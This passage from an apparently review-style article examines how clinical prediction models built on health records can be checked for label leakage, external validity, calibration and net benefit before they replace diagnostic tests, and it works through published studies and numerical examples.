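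That last feature would be valuable in any model that decides who skips a test, since "not sure" is a good reason to do the test. The ratio of between 12 and 16 is harder to use, because the release gives neither the counts behind it nor the number of healthy babies InfEHR flagged. If the ratio compared sensitivities, the current rules would have to find fewer than about one in twelve affected babies. No better test is available, so these cases were confirmed by doctors' opinion.

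For now, InfEHR could help doctors decide which babies to treat or watch, but they would still do blood cultures. *Artificial Intelligence for Neonatal Sepsis Prediction* argues for keeping cultures because they identify the organism, so doctors know which drug to use, and no current model can do that.

### Training on imprecise labels

Reliable labels for who has a disease are so expensive that researchers rarely have enough of them to train a model. They can instead train on poor labels and save the good ones for testing. *Identifying anaphylaxis using weakly-supervised prediction models and natural language processing* uses this approach for severe allergic reactions. Its models are trained on codes and on mentions of the reaction in doctors' notes, then evaluated on charts that experts have reviewed.

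WEST, a transformer for rare diseases from Harvard and Boston Children's Hospital, uses some expert labels in training as well. *A weakly supervised transformer for rare disease diagnosis and subphenotyping from EHRs* (2026) is the published paper, and an earlier version, *A Weakly Supervised Transformer to Support Rare Disease Diagnosis* (Greco, Yang and colleagues, 2025), gives the details. For pulmonary hypertension (high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs), the researchers had 531 patients whose status came from expert chart review or a disease registry. Another 13,774 had a code suggesting the disease but no expert verdict.

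An existing program estimated the probability of disease for each of the 13,774 patients, and the researchers adjusted these estimates to fit the expert labels. They then trained the transformer on both groups, repeating the expert-labelled patients so that the larger group did not outweigh them. After each round of training, the model's own predictions replaced the estimates for the 13,774, while the expert labels stayed fixed. NCATS, the American research agency that supported the work, quotes Tianxi Cai, one of the researchers, as saying of the imprecise labels, "We acknowledge they're not perfect" (*WEST AI Algorithm May Help Speed Diagnosis of Rare Diseases*, 2026).

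Repeated updating can reduce random errors, because a patient whose record looks like those of confirmed patients will move towards the right label. But it adds no new information about any patient. If doctors routinely overlook the disease in a certain type of patient, and the expert-labelled group contains few such patients, each round may make the model more confident in the same mistake.

Greco and colleagues tested the model only against expert labels, which is the right approach. They set aside 106 of the 531 patients and split them into halves. They used one half to pick the best version of the model and the other to score it, then swapped the halves and repeated the process. The model, WEST, reached an AUC of 0.913, compared with 0.858 for the program that supplied the initial estimates and 0.845 for counting the relevant codes. At a sensitivity of 85%, its positive predictive value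 was 88%.

With 53 patients in each half, changing one or two verdicts could move these figures by several points. The 88% would also be lower in a clinic where the disease was less common than among the reviewed patients. More importantly for test replacement, every patient in the study already had a code pointing to pulmonary hypertension. WEST can help sort the true codes from the doubtful ones. Testing whether it can find the disease in children nobody has suspected of having it would take a different study, with expert review or heart tests for some children without such a code.

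## Checking for leaked answers and testing at other hospitals

Models other than WEST also use records that already point to the diagnosis, often without their developers noticing. A metformin prescription, a code for diabetic eye disease or a visit to a diabetes clinic usually means that a blood test has already shown diabetes, so a model that uses these inputs still depends indirectly on blood tests.

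Label leakage is the use of inputs that already contain the answer or that staff recorded after they knew it. A model with leaked inputs does well on old records but badly on the patients it is meant for, who have not had the test.

### Codes from the same hospital stay

Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, showed how much label leakage can raise a model's measured performance. They used the records of 180,640 patients in MIMIC-IV to train three standard models to predict whether a patient would die in hospital, using only the diagnosis codes from the same stay. The AUCs were between 0.971 and 0.976, higher than those of published models that also used many other inputs from the record.

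The codes behind these predictions explain the result. In one model, cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by 220, brain death by 113 and palliative care by 98. The other two models relied heavily on palliative care and do-not-resuscitate status. Ramadan and colleagues describe an imaginary patient who arrives with unexplained stomach pain, turns out to have appendicitis, goes into septic shock and dies after a cardiac arrest. A prediction might help on the first day, when a doctor knows only about the stomach pain.

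Some leaks are harder to spot. In one model, the 17th most important input was a code for a superficial injury to the cornea. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that staff record this injury when the patient has no more serious problem, so the code indicates that the patient is fairly stable.

Ramadan and colleagues also reviewed 100 frequently cited prediction studies based on MIMIC-IV or its predecessor, MIMIC-III. Of these, 92 predicted an outcome during the patient's current hospital stay, and 37 of the 92 (40.2%) used diagnosis codes from that stay as inputs. The documentation of both databases makes clear that these codes are assigned after discharge. They suspect that the error is at least as common in studies of private hospital data, which outsiders cannot check, but they have no evidence for this.

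American hospitals also mark whether each condition was present on admission, but this mark doesn't show which codes are safe to use. Coders add it after they have assigned the codes, and it reflects when the disease began rather than when anyone knew of it.

### When the order gives the answer away

Removing the codes for a disease does not remove the traces of its tests. *Comparative analysis, applications, and interpretation of electronic health record-based stroke phenotyping methods* (Thangaraj, Kummer and colleagues, 2020) describes 75 models trained to find stroke patients in the records of a New York hospital system, with the stroke codes withheld. Their average AUC was 0.963. The most important inputs were most often procedure codes for CT and MRI scans of the brain and scans of the arteries that supply it. The models used no scan results, but doctors order these scans largely because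 they suspect a stroke.

That design suited the study's main purpose, which was to find past stroke patients for research. Some of these patients had no stroke code from their hospital stay. Among patients the stroke service had treated, 13.5% received the code only at a later outpatient visit, and 90% of those coded late had already had a head CT scan. But the same model would be useless for deciding who can skip the scan.

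An input can leak the answer in one use and be harmless in another. *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* (2023) makes this argument against the usual "no time machine rule", which forbids only information from the future. A scan order placed before the prediction is allowed under this rule, but it still gives the model information about what the doctor was thinking.

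Laboratory orders carry the same information on a much larger scale. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals and 272 kinds of laboratory test. After they adjusted for age, sex and race, the presence of an order, whatever the result, was associated with three-year survival for 233 of the tests (86%). For 211 of those, patients who had the test were more likely to die. For the other 22, mostly tests that doctors order at routine check-ups, such as cholesterol, patients who had the test were more likely to live.

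The time when a test was ordered predicted survival better than its result did for 118 of the 174 tests where either one improved predictions based on age, sex and race. Hospitals seldom draw blood at 4 am from patients who are doing well. Of patients whose white blood cell count was normal at 4 am, 85.4% survived three years, compared with 93.0% of those whose count was abnormally low at 4 pm.

Part of this could be biological, because some laboratory values vary through the day, and part of it is that inpatients have their blood taken early. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes a similar bias, which arises because doctors test sicker patients more often, and reports control analyses that measure how much the pattern of testing contributes to its model's predictions. Developers of other models could run similar analyses.

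### What happens when doctors stop ordering

Doctors' suspicion is a good predictor of disease because doctors are often right. A model that relies on the suspicion shown by test orders will work as long as doctors keep ordering those tests, but a test-free approach is meant to replace them.

Suppose the model in the worked example of 10,000 patients flags exactly the 1,000 for whom doctors ordered a preliminary blood test, and 120 of them have the disease. The miss rate is 0.89%, below the testing threshold of 1.31%. The hospital adopts the model, and doctors who trust it to catch the disease order the preliminary test half as often, for sick and healthy patients alike. The unchanged model now flags 500 patients, 60 of them sick. The remaining 9,500 include 140 sick patients, a miss rate of 1.47%, which is above the threshold. If doctors stopped ordering the preliminary test, the model would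 flag nobody and the miss rate would be 2%, the same as with no model.

### Five checks for leakage

The checks go in this order because each needs the one before it.

Researchers first set each patient's prediction date from the written statement of use, for instance a week before a routine appointment. They then give the model only what the record contained on that date. An entry counts from when staff stored it in the computer, which can be weeks after the event it describes. Ramadan and colleagues recommend using storage times and stating briefly in each paper when each kind of input becomes available. MIMIC has no storage times for diagnosis codes, so with that dataset it is safest to use only codes from earlier stays. Even these can change if an insurer disputes the bill.

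Next, the researchers drop everything that staff recorded after suspicion began. Records seldom show when that was, so a clinician has to list the signs of a work-up for the disease, such as a referral, a first scan order or a preliminary blood test. The researchers cut each record at the earliest of these signs. For patients who never had a work-up, they need to cut the record at a comparable point, because if only the sick patients' records stop early, the model can learn to recognise a short record. They can keep symptoms if the model is meant for patients who already have them, but they should remove the orders that followed.

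The third check removes older entries that still depend on the test having been done, such as complications of the disease, drugs for it, visits to specialists who treat it and later procedures. One way to find them is to list the model's most important inputs and ask a clinician whether each could appear in the record of someone who had never had the test. This would have caught the brain scans in the stroke models, but it might not have caught the scratched cornea.

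The fourth check is to retrain the model without data from the last few months before each diagnosis. Placido, Yuan and colleagues did this in *A deep learning algorithm to predict risk of pancreatic cancer* (2023). They trained a transformer on the sequences of diagnosis codes of 6.2 million patients in a Danish national registry, 23,985 of whom had pancreatic cancer. Doctors usually find this cancer late, when few patients survive five years.

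The Danish patients received about four codes each in the three months before their cancer diagnosis, and about one each in the three months before that. In the last six months, the most informative codes included jaundice, weight loss, abdominal pain and tumours of the digestive organs, which would make a doctor think of pancreatic cancer. Leaving out codes from the final months lowered the AUC for predicting cancer within three years.

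| Codes left out before diagnosis | AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.879 |
| Last 3 months | 0.843 |
| Last 6 months | 0.829 |
| Last 12 months | 0.827 |

The loss is much larger among the people a clinic would call in. Placido and colleagues imagined screening a million people over 50 and following up the 1,000 with the highest scores for cancer within a year. About 320 of the 1,000 would have cancer if the model used all the codes, but only about 70 if the last three months were left out. Doctors were probably already working toward a diagnosis for most of the 320. The 70 are still worth finding, and Placido and colleagues treat that figure as a conservative estimate of the additional cancers the model would find.

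The gap should be at least as long as the usual work-up. Three months may be enough for pancreatic cancer but would be far too short for dementia or lung fibrosis, where years can pass between the first complaint and the diagnosis. A gap also changes the task from detecting a disease now to predicting one later, so results are needed both with and without it, and the useful figure is the difference between them.

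The last check is to run the model on patients whom no one suspected of having the disease, meaning those with no related order, referral or symptom on file. These patients depend on the model most, because no doctor is looking for the disease. If the AUC in this group falls close to 0.5, the model's predictions relied mainly on signs of what doctors already suspected. The researchers need to run reference tests on at least a random sample of the group, because these patients have not been tested.

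An easier, partial check is to compare only patients who have all had the same test, so the model cannot separate the sick from the healthy by who was tested. *Identification of patients at risk for pancreatic cancer in a 3-year timeframe* describes a model that predicts the cancer two and a half to three years ahead from diagnoses and laboratory values. Its AUC was 0.742 and stayed about the same among people who had already had a cross-sectional scan, such as a CT. This suggests the model was not merely picking out people who had been sent for scans. The 0.742 is also a more cautious estimate than 0.879 of what records can reveal well before a diagnosis.

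### CLDD against the five checks

Zhao and colleagues split each patient's codes by time, after the first 80%. Their Methods section gives no rule for keeping an admission whole or for ordering codes within one, so the cut can fall inside a single stay, although they write that the split has the effect of "preventing data leakage".

The 80% cut will often fall inside a patient's last stay. If a patient has two stays with 11 new codes from each, the first 80% of the 22 codes covers the whole first stay and about seven codes from the second, and the other four are hidden. CLDD then has to complete a list that a coder wrote in one sitting, given most of that list. The cut falls inside the last stay whenever that stay supplied more than a fifth of the patient's codes, which is always true for patients with two, three or four stays of similar size.

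In a published case study of a patient with diabetic nerve damage, CLDD recovered both the bone infection in the foot and "other bone involvement in diseases classified elsewhere", a code that coders add when another disease causes a bone problem. The two codes describe one infection and normally enter the record together. If the record were cut between them, the visible code would reveal the hidden one.

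| Check | What Zhao and colleagues did |
|---|---|
| Fix a prediction date | Cut each record after 80% of its codes, wherever that fell |
| Drop entries made after suspicion began | Kept them |
| Remove codes that presuppose the test | Kept them, including past coronary angioplasty and long-term use of anticoagulants |
| Leave a gap before diagnosis | Left none, so known and hidden codes can come from one stay |
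| Score patients no one suspected | Used only patients with at least two admissions and a recorded procedure |

The first problem is easy to fix. Every patient in the data has at least two admissions, so Zhao and colleagues could hide the whole last admission and rerun the test. CLDD recovered about 8% of hidden codes under the more lenient split, and it may well do worse under this stricter one. The other four checks would take more work, because they have to be done separately for each disease and there are 2,000 codes.

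### Testing a finished model elsewhere

A model can pass all five checks and still fail at another hospital. External validation means applying the finished model to patients from a hospital or database not used in its training, and measuring its accuracy again. The researchers should not change anything first, including the cut-off, because a model adjusted to the new patients is a different model.

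Placido and colleagues tested their Danish model on the records of American military veterans, changing only the diagnosis codes, which they translated from one edition of the ICD to another. They also trained a new model from scratch on the veterans' records, which shows how much of the drop in performance comes from moving the model. The right-hand column shows how many times more cancers there were among the 1,000 highest-scoring people in a million than would be expected among 1,000 people chosen at random.

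| Model and patients | AUC | Cancers found, compared with chance |
|---|---|---|
| Danish model, Danish patients | 0.879 | 105 times |
| Danish model, American veterans | 0.710 | 57 times |
| Model trained on veterans, American veterans | 0.775 | 80 times |

The AUC fell by 0.169. Training on the veterans' data recovered 0.065 of this loss, so that part came from rules that did not suit the new records. The other 0.104 remained. Veterans with and without cancer may be harder to tell apart, their records may be less informative, and there were far fewer cancers to learn from (about 3,900).

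Placido and colleagues conclude that a health system unlike the one where a model was built needs a model trained on its own patients. Few hospitals have enough patients for that. They point out that testing a model takes much less data than training one, so a smaller hospital can at least find out how well an imported model works before relying on it.

Other models have performed better when tested elsewhere. In *Medical history predicts phenome-wide disease onset*, Steinfeldt, Wild and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network on the medical histories of 502,460 UK Biobank participants to predict the onset of 1,883 conditions. Adding the network's output to age and sex significantly improved predictions for 1,774 of them (94%). They then applied the unmodified models to 229,830 people in the US cohort All of Us, nearly half of them not white. The improvement held up for 1,347 of the 1,500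 conditions they could examine (90%).

This is a demanding test because the two populations differ so much, and the result is good evidence that medical history is informative in both countries. But it shows only that history still added something to age and sex, so accuracy for any one disease could still have dropped considerably.

Delphi-2M and ZCoR-IPF also lost little performance on outside data, but that data differed less from their training data. ZCoR-IPF was trained on one set of American insurance claims and tested on another, and Delphi-2M was trained on data from one northern European country with public health care and tested on data from another.

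### Why accuracy drops

Coding habits probably account for much of the loss in the pancreatic cancer study. The median Danish patient had 22 codes over 23 years, about one a year, while the median veteran had 188 over 12 years, about 16 a year. Three new codes in a month would therefore be alarming for a Danish patient but ordinary for a veteran. Placido and colleagues suggest that billing, doctors' reporting habits and patients' readiness to seek care all contributed. The comparison of SickKids and Stanford showed that differences between two children's hospitals can be just as large.

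Test-ordering habits vary in the same way. Agniel and colleagues warn that a model built on them might be useful only at the two hospitals they studied. Such a model would also need updating as hospitals change their routines.

The mix of patients also affects AUC. Men made up 86% of the veterans but half of the Danes. Part of any model's AUC comes from easy comparisons, such as an old man against a young woman. When most patients are older men, the model must more often distinguish between similar people, so its AUC can fall even if it weighs every risk factor correctly.

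Codes also change between editions and countries. The Danish records use ICD-8 until 1994 and ICD-10 after, whereas the veterans' records use ICD-9 until 2015. Translation tables connect the editions, but one old code may correspond to several new ones. Ramadan and colleagues translated all their codes into one edition before training. Zhao and colleagues translated theirs only to colour a chart of the results. If a hospital has only ICD-10 records, nearly two-thirds of the period that CLDD learned from uses codes that won't appear in the hospital's records.

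Finally, a diagnosis code can be less reliable in one place than in another. In Denmark, 88% of the pancreatic cancer cases used for training also appeared in the national cancer registry. Among the veterans, only 32.4% of patients with a pancreatic cancer code appeared in a cancer registry. Some of the other codes were for a screening visit or a past illness, and some were errors. Placido and colleagues therefore counted a veteran as a case only if the patient had both the code and a matching registry entry. In a validation study that relied on codes alone, about two-thirds of the cases would have been doubtful.

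CLDD has no external validation, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that using data from a single hospital may limit how widely their results apply. Testing the model elsewhere would also be awkward because testers would first have to fit parameters for each new patient while keeping its other parameters fixed.

### How often anyone checks

*Enhancing Patient Outcome Prediction Through Deep Learning With Sequential Diagnosis Codes* (Hama, 2025) reviewed 84 studies of neural networks trained on sequences of diagnosis codes. Only seven (8%) tested the model on a different group of patients from a later time or another place, and four of those used another place. A quarter of the training datasets were MIMIC-III, which consists of intensive care patients. Hama judged 59 of the 84 studies (70%) to be at high risk of bias, mostly because of how they handled outcomes that few patients had.

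The search ended in May 2023. Several newer models, including Delphi-2M, have had outside tests, so the share is probably higher now.

Hama also found a weakness in the most common task, predicting the diagnoses at a patient's next visit. Many of those diagnoses are old ones that a coder enters again. One model's precision fell by about half when it had to predict diseases new to the patient. Zhao and colleagues avoid most of this problem by removing codes already on file.

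External validation can miss leakage. Doctors in London and New York both order a brain scan when they suspect a stroke, so a model that depends on scan orders can look equally good in both cities. External validation also won't reveal undiagnosed disease if both hospitals judge the model by their diagnosis codes. Researchers should therefore check for leakage before testing the model at a second hospital, and that hospital should use reference tests wherever it can.

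### Models that detect general ill health

Sick people have more codes, drugs and appointments in their health records than healthy people, whatever they are sick with. A model trained to find one disease may mostly learn to recognise that someone is sick, a problem known as outcome conflation, and its predictions can still look excellent.

Suppose the 10,000 patients in the worked example consist of the 200 with the disease, 2,000 with some other serious illness and 7,800 in good health. A model scores them only on how ill they seem. It ranks each of the 200 above all 7,800 healthy patients and, on average, above half of the 2,000 with other illnesses. The AUC is (7,800 + 1,000) / 9,800, or 0.90, although the model has learned nothing specific to the disease.

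Placido and colleagues also tried a simpler pancreatic cancer model that ignored the order of the codes, and it may have detected mainly general ill health. Its AUC was 0.807, but its 1,000 highest-scoring people had only about twice as many cancers as 1,000 people chosen at random would have. They did not test whether general ill health explains this, but a score that mainly separates sick people from healthy ones would perform in much the same way. General ill health might also explain at least part of the gains over age and sex that Steinfeldt and colleagues found for 94% of conditions.

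Researchers can test for the problem in three ways. They can recalculate the AUC using only patients with other serious illnesses as the comparison group, which would give 0.5 in the example. They can check whether a simple count of past codes does as well as the model. They can also check whether the model's score predicts something unrelated, such as a broken hip, as well as it predicts the disease.

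CLDD is less exposed to this fault because it ranks diseases within one patient, and general illness raises all of that patient's scores together. Models that score patients for one disease at a time are more exposed. A hospital that used them for many diseases would keep sending the same frail people for every test and would not test anyone who seemed well, including a healthy-looking 50-year-old with an early cancer.

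## Checking the predicted probabilities and counting misses

A model can pass the leakage checks and rank patients well at a second hospital and still give them the wrong probabilities. In the worked example, a patient should skip the test only if the risk of disease is below the testing threshold of about 1.3%, and ranking patients by risk does not show which of them are below it.

### Same ranking, different decisions

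Suppose models A and B rank every patient in the same order, so their AUCs are identical. For one group of 1,000 patients, model A predicts a risk of 1%, at which testing would do more harm than good, and model B predicts 3%, at which testing is worthwhile. If 30 of these patients have the disease, model B's prediction is correct, and a hospital that relied on model A would skip the tests and miss all 30 cases. If only 10 have it, model A's prediction is correct, and a hospital that relied on model B would wrongly test all 1,000.

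Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe two models that predict a person's ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke, which researchers compared on the records of 2 million British patients. The AUC was 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. QRISK2-2011 was well calibrated, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the usual cut-off of 20%, QRISK2-2011 would have selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would have selected 206.

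Overestimating risk leads to unnecessary tests and treatment, but underestimating it is more dangerous when a model decides who skips a test. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example using ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. ADNEX has an AUC of 0.91. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but doctors following the model would then advise even women at very high risk against extensive surgery.

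### Four measures of calibration

The observed-to-expected ratio is the number of patients who have the disease divided by the number the model predicted, which is the sum of the predicted probabilities. In a test of ADNEX on 894 women, 434 had malignant tumours and the ratio was 1.23, so the model had predicted about 353. A ratio above 1 means the predictions are too low on average.

The calibration slope shows whether the predictions are too spread out. Researchers fit a line that relates the predicted probability $\hat p$ to the actual probability $q$, with both expressed as the logarithm of the odds:

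$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = a + b\,\ln\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}$$

The slope $b$ should be 1. If it is below 1, the predictions are too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones. ADNEX had a slope of 0.93, which is close to ideal.

A calibration curve plots the observed rate of disease against the predicted one. If the model is well calibrated, the curve follows the diagonal.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a patient with the disease and 0 for one without. Lower is better, but the score also depends on how common the disease is, so it is hard to interpret alone. In the worked example, predicting 2% for every patient gives a score of 0.0196, which is close to the perfect score of 0 even though the predictions don't distinguish patients with the disease from those without it.

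### What the averages conceal

All four measures can look good when the model is badly wrong about the patients who would skip the test. Suppose that the model in the worked example makes these predictions:

| Group | Patients | Predicted risk | Predicted cases | Actual cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 15% | 150 | 120 |
| Unflagged, highest scores | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 40 |
| Unflagged, the rest | 8,000 | 0.5% | 40 | 40 |
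| All | 10,000 | 2% | 200 | 200 |

The middle group would skip the test because its predicted risk is below 1.3%, but its actual risk is 4%. The observed-to-expected ratio is exactly 1 because the model predicts 30 too many cases among flagged patients and 30 too few in the middle group.

The fitted line has a slope of about 0.82, which suggests that the predictions are somewhat too extreme. But using the line to correct every prediction would raise the middle group's predicted risk only to about 1.4%, a third of its true risk.

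The Brier score is 0.0186, and it would be 0.0184 if every group had the right prediction. Half of that tiny difference comes from the flagged patients, because both errors are three percentage points for 1,000 patients. But the error for flagged patients is harmless, since a patient needs the test whether the risk is 12% or 15%.

The calibration curve shows the problem, but it is hard to see on a plot that runs from 0% to 100%, because the middle group's point is only 3 percentage points above the diagonal. Researchers should therefore draw a second plot of the range from 0% to about 5%, with confidence intervals, and report the observed rate among patients just below the cut-off. A statistical test is a poor substitute for these checks. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues call the widely used Hosmer–Lemeshow test outdated, partly because researchers sometimes take a non-significant result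 in a small study as proof of good calibration.

A calibration curve shows averages, so even if the curve is perfect, patients with a predicted risk of 1% may include some with a true risk of 3% and others with a true risk of 0.5%. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues suggest plotting separate curves for subgroups. For a model that reads health records, patients with short or incomplete records are an obvious subgroup, because Delphi-2M predicted low rates for people whose hospital records were missing.

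Calibration also depends on how researchers decided who has the disease. Guo et al. found that diagnosis codes had an average sensitivity of 20% for conditions defined by a blood test. A model perfectly calibrated against the codes for such a condition would predict about 1% for patients whose true risk was 5%.

### Why low-risk patients get predictions that are too low

A common cause of poor calibration is overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in its training data. Its predictions for new patients are then too extreme, so patients whose predicted risk is low enough to skip a test tend to have a higher risk than predicted.

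More data improves calibration, but a model may need a lot of it. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) compares a standard statistical method with foundation models in a simulation where the researchers knew every patient's true risk. Foundation models learn from many datasets in advance, so they might be expected to need less data for each new task. Even 3,000 patients did not guarantee good calibration for any of the models.

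The model that best separates patients with an outcome from those without it may not be the best calibrated. *A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records* (Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues, 2025) compared six foundation models on 14 prediction tasks, using the records of more than 6 million patients from Columbia University's medical centre and MIMIC-IV. It ranked these models and the best conventional one from 1 (best) to 7 on each task. MOTOR was the best at separating patients, with an average rank of 1.79 at Columbia and 1.33 on MIMIC-IV, but its average ranks for calibration were 4.71 and 4.67.

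The differences in calibration were small when the researchers used 100,000 labelled patients to adapt the models to each task. With fewer patients, the conventional models had a more consistent advantage. The foundation models also did little to improve ranking for stroke and a type of leukaemia, which each affected fewer than 1% of patients.

### Adjusting for a different disease rate

A model's probabilities depend on how common the disease was among the patients it was trained on. If it moves to a place where the disease is rarer, it will usually overestimate risk. The standard correction is to convert each probability to odds, multiply by the ratio of the new disease odds to the old, and convert back. If $\pi$ is the share of patients with the disease,

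$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}/(1-\pi_{\text{new}})}{\pi_{\text{old}}/(1-\pi_{\text{old}})}$$

Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk for a patient in a specialist clinic where 5% of patients have the disease, and a general practice where 0.5% have it wants to use the same model. Adjusting the prediction for the lower prevalence means multiplying its odds (0.1/0.9, or 0.111) by 0.0955, the ratio of the odds of disease in the general practice to those in the clinic. This gives odds of 0.0106, which is a probability of about 1%.

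Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 10,000 clinic patients, 500 are sick. Suppose that 50 of the sick patients and 450 of the 9,500 healthy ones get a prediction of 10%. Of 10,000 patients in the practice, only 50 are sick. If the same proportions of sick and healthy patients get that prediction, it goes to 5 sick and 471 healthy patients, so about 1% of those who get it have the disease. With a testing threshold of 1.3%, the clinic should test patients with this prediction and the practice should not.

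A model moved from the practice to the clinic would make the opposite and more dangerous error of predicting 1% for patients whose risk is 10%.

The same arithmetic can reveal inconsistencies in published figures. For their heart failure model, Lu and colleagues report a sensitivity of 95%, a specificity of 92.3% and a positive predictive value of 78.6%. These three figures are consistent only if about 23% of patients have heart failure, but doctors had diagnosed it in 12.7%. At 12.7%, the positive predictive value would be about 64%.

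### When the adjustment fails

The correction assumes that sick patients' records look the same in both places, and that healthy patients' records do too, which is often wrong. Patients with a disease in a specialist clinic may have had it for years and have many related codes, while those in general practice may have few. Recording habits also differ. Jeanselme and colleagues counted an average of 118.4 distinct events per year in Columbia's records and 28.6 in Stanford's.

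The correction can even go in the wrong direction if the model's inputs already account for the difference between the two places. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues describe a model for blocked coronary arteries that was developed on 5,677 patients with chest pain, 31% of whom had the disease, and then tested on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, Austria, 44% of whom had it. The formula would multiply every Innsbruck patient's odds by about 1.75, but the model was already overestimating risk there, probably because those patients had more of the risk factors it used. Its slope was only 0.63, so the predictions were also too extreme. The researchers improved calibration by re-estimating the weight of each risk factor on the Innsbruck data.

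A hospital also has to know its own disease rate. If it estimates the rate from diagnosis codes, the estimate will probably be too low, and the correction will then make every prediction too low.

It is safer to recalibrate the model on local patients who have all had the reference test, by fitting the line described above. In the simulation, the foundation models and the standard method had equivalent calibration after both were recalibrated on 500 local patients. However, 500 patients may be too few for a rare disease, because they would include only about ten cases if 2% of patients had it.

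### ZCoR-IPF at real disease rates

At a very strict cut-off, a reported 73% of the men and 67% of the women flagged by ZCoR-IPF, the model that screens for lung scarring, would have the disease. Both figures assume a disease rate of 5%, which the developers used for every group to compare the groups. At the 0.04% rate in the Mayo Clinic's sample, the figures fall to about 1.8% and 1.4%.

The next table shows the Mayo Clinic's sample at the less strict cut-off, where the sensitivity was 52% and the specificity was 95%.

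| | IPF diagnosis | No IPF diagnosis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 164 | 43,048 | 43,212 |
| Not flagged | 151 | 817,917 | 818,068 |
| Total | 315 | 860,965 | 861,280 |

About one in 260 people flagged by ZCoR-IPF has a diagnosis, compared with roughly one in three if 5% of people had the disease. Being flagged raises a person's odds about tenfold, but the risk remains small because it was very small to begin with. A health system that scanned everyone flagged would perform 43,212 CT scans to find 164 cases.

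The model's miss rate is only 0.02%, but it would be only 0.04% if the model flagged nobody, and the model leaves 151 of the 315 cases (48%) unflagged. A miss rate therefore means little unless researchers also report the rate when nobody is flagged and the share of cases the model leaves unflagged.

These figures rely on diagnosis codes, and IPF is often undiagnosed. If the disease were ten times as common as the codes suggest, about one in 27 flagged people would have it, and the miss rate would be about ten times higher.

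Few people in a general sample like this are due for a CT scan, so skipping scans for unflagged people would avoid few scans. Doctors order these scans mostly for people with signs such as persistent breathlessness. If 20% of those people had IPF, and ZCoR-IPF worked as well for them as for everyone else, about 11% of the people it didn't flag would have the disease, which is too many to leave without a scan.

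### How many unflagged patients to test

To show that a miss rate is below the threshold, researchers have to give the reference test to a random sample of unflagged patients. If the true miss rate is $m$, the chance that $n$ of these patients include no case is $(1-m)^n$, which is 5% when $m$ is about $3/n$. So if researchers test $n$ patients and find no cases, they can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below $3/n$.

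For a threshold of 1.31%, a sample of 229 patients with no cases would be enough. But the true miss rate in the worked example is 0.89%, so a sample of 229 would include no cases only about 13% of the time. The study would usually fail even though the true miss rate is below the threshold.

A larger study can allow for some misses. Let $m_0$ be the threshold and $m_1$ the true miss rate. The required number of patients is roughly

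$$n = \frac{\left(1.645\sqrt{m_0(1-m_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)}\right)^2}{(m_0-m_1)^2}$$

With 1.645, a model whose miss rate is really at the threshold has at most a 5% chance of being approved, and with 0.84, a model whose miss rate is $m_1$ has an 80% chance. For a threshold of 1.31% and an $m_1$ of 0.89%, the study needs about 4,000 patients. Researchers would expect to find about 36 missed cases among them if the miss rate were $m_1$, and about 52 if it were at the threshold. The model would pass if they found 40 or fewer.

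| True miss rate | Unflagged patients to test, for a threshold of 1.31% |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | About 400 |
| 0.5% | About 900 |
| 0.89% | About 4,000 |
| 1.1% | About 17,000 |

Testing 4,000 of the 9,000 unflagged patients is a lot of work, but the hospital has to do it only once for each version of the model and each group of patients. If the hospital also routinely tested the 1,000 highest-scoring unflagged patients, the miss rate among the remaining 8,000 would be 0.5%, and the study would need to test only about 900 of them.

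Ruling out more dangerous diseases requires much stronger evidence. At a threshold of 0.13%, researchers would have to test about 2,300 unflagged patients and find no cases. They would have an 80% chance of finding none only if the true miss rate were about 0.01%, or one patient in 10,000.

The usual advice on sample size, cited by Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, is to include at least 200 patients with the disease and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve. A study that meets this minimum could still have too few low-risk patients to distinguish a miss rate of 1% from one of 3%.

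### Net benefit

Net benefit combines the cases a model finds and the unnecessary tests it causes into one number. Researchers calculate it at a given testing threshold $t$. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, define it as

$$\text{net benefit} = \text{Se}\,\pi - (1-\text{Sp})(1-\pi)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

where Se and Sp are the model's sensitivity and specificity. The last fraction sets how much an unnecessary test counts against a case found. At a threshold of 1.31% it is 0.0133, so finding one case is worth about 75 unnecessary tests. The table gives the net benefit for the 10,000 patients in the worked example.

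| Who has the test | Sick patients tested | Healthy patients tested | Net benefit, in cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone | 200 | 9,800 | 70 |
| The 1,000 flagged patients | 120 | 880 | 108 |
| Flagged patients and the next 1,000 | 160 | 1,840 | 136 |

Testing only the flagged patients has the same net benefit as finding 108 cases with no unnecessary tests. The last row shows the result if the model had predicted the middle group's correct risk of 4% instead of 1%. Its ranking of patients, and so its AUC, would be the same, and its Brier score would be only about 0.5% better. But the wrong predictions reduce the net benefit by the equivalent of 27 cases, a fifth of the net benefit possible.

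In decision curve analysis, researchers repeat this calculation for a range of thresholds and plot the results. This is useful because doctors and patients disagree about the right threshold. For ADNEX, clinicians from different countries gave thresholds between 5% and 40%. In the worked example, testing the 1,000 flagged patients is better than testing everyone or nobody at any threshold between 0.89% (the miss rate) and 12% (the positive predictive value).

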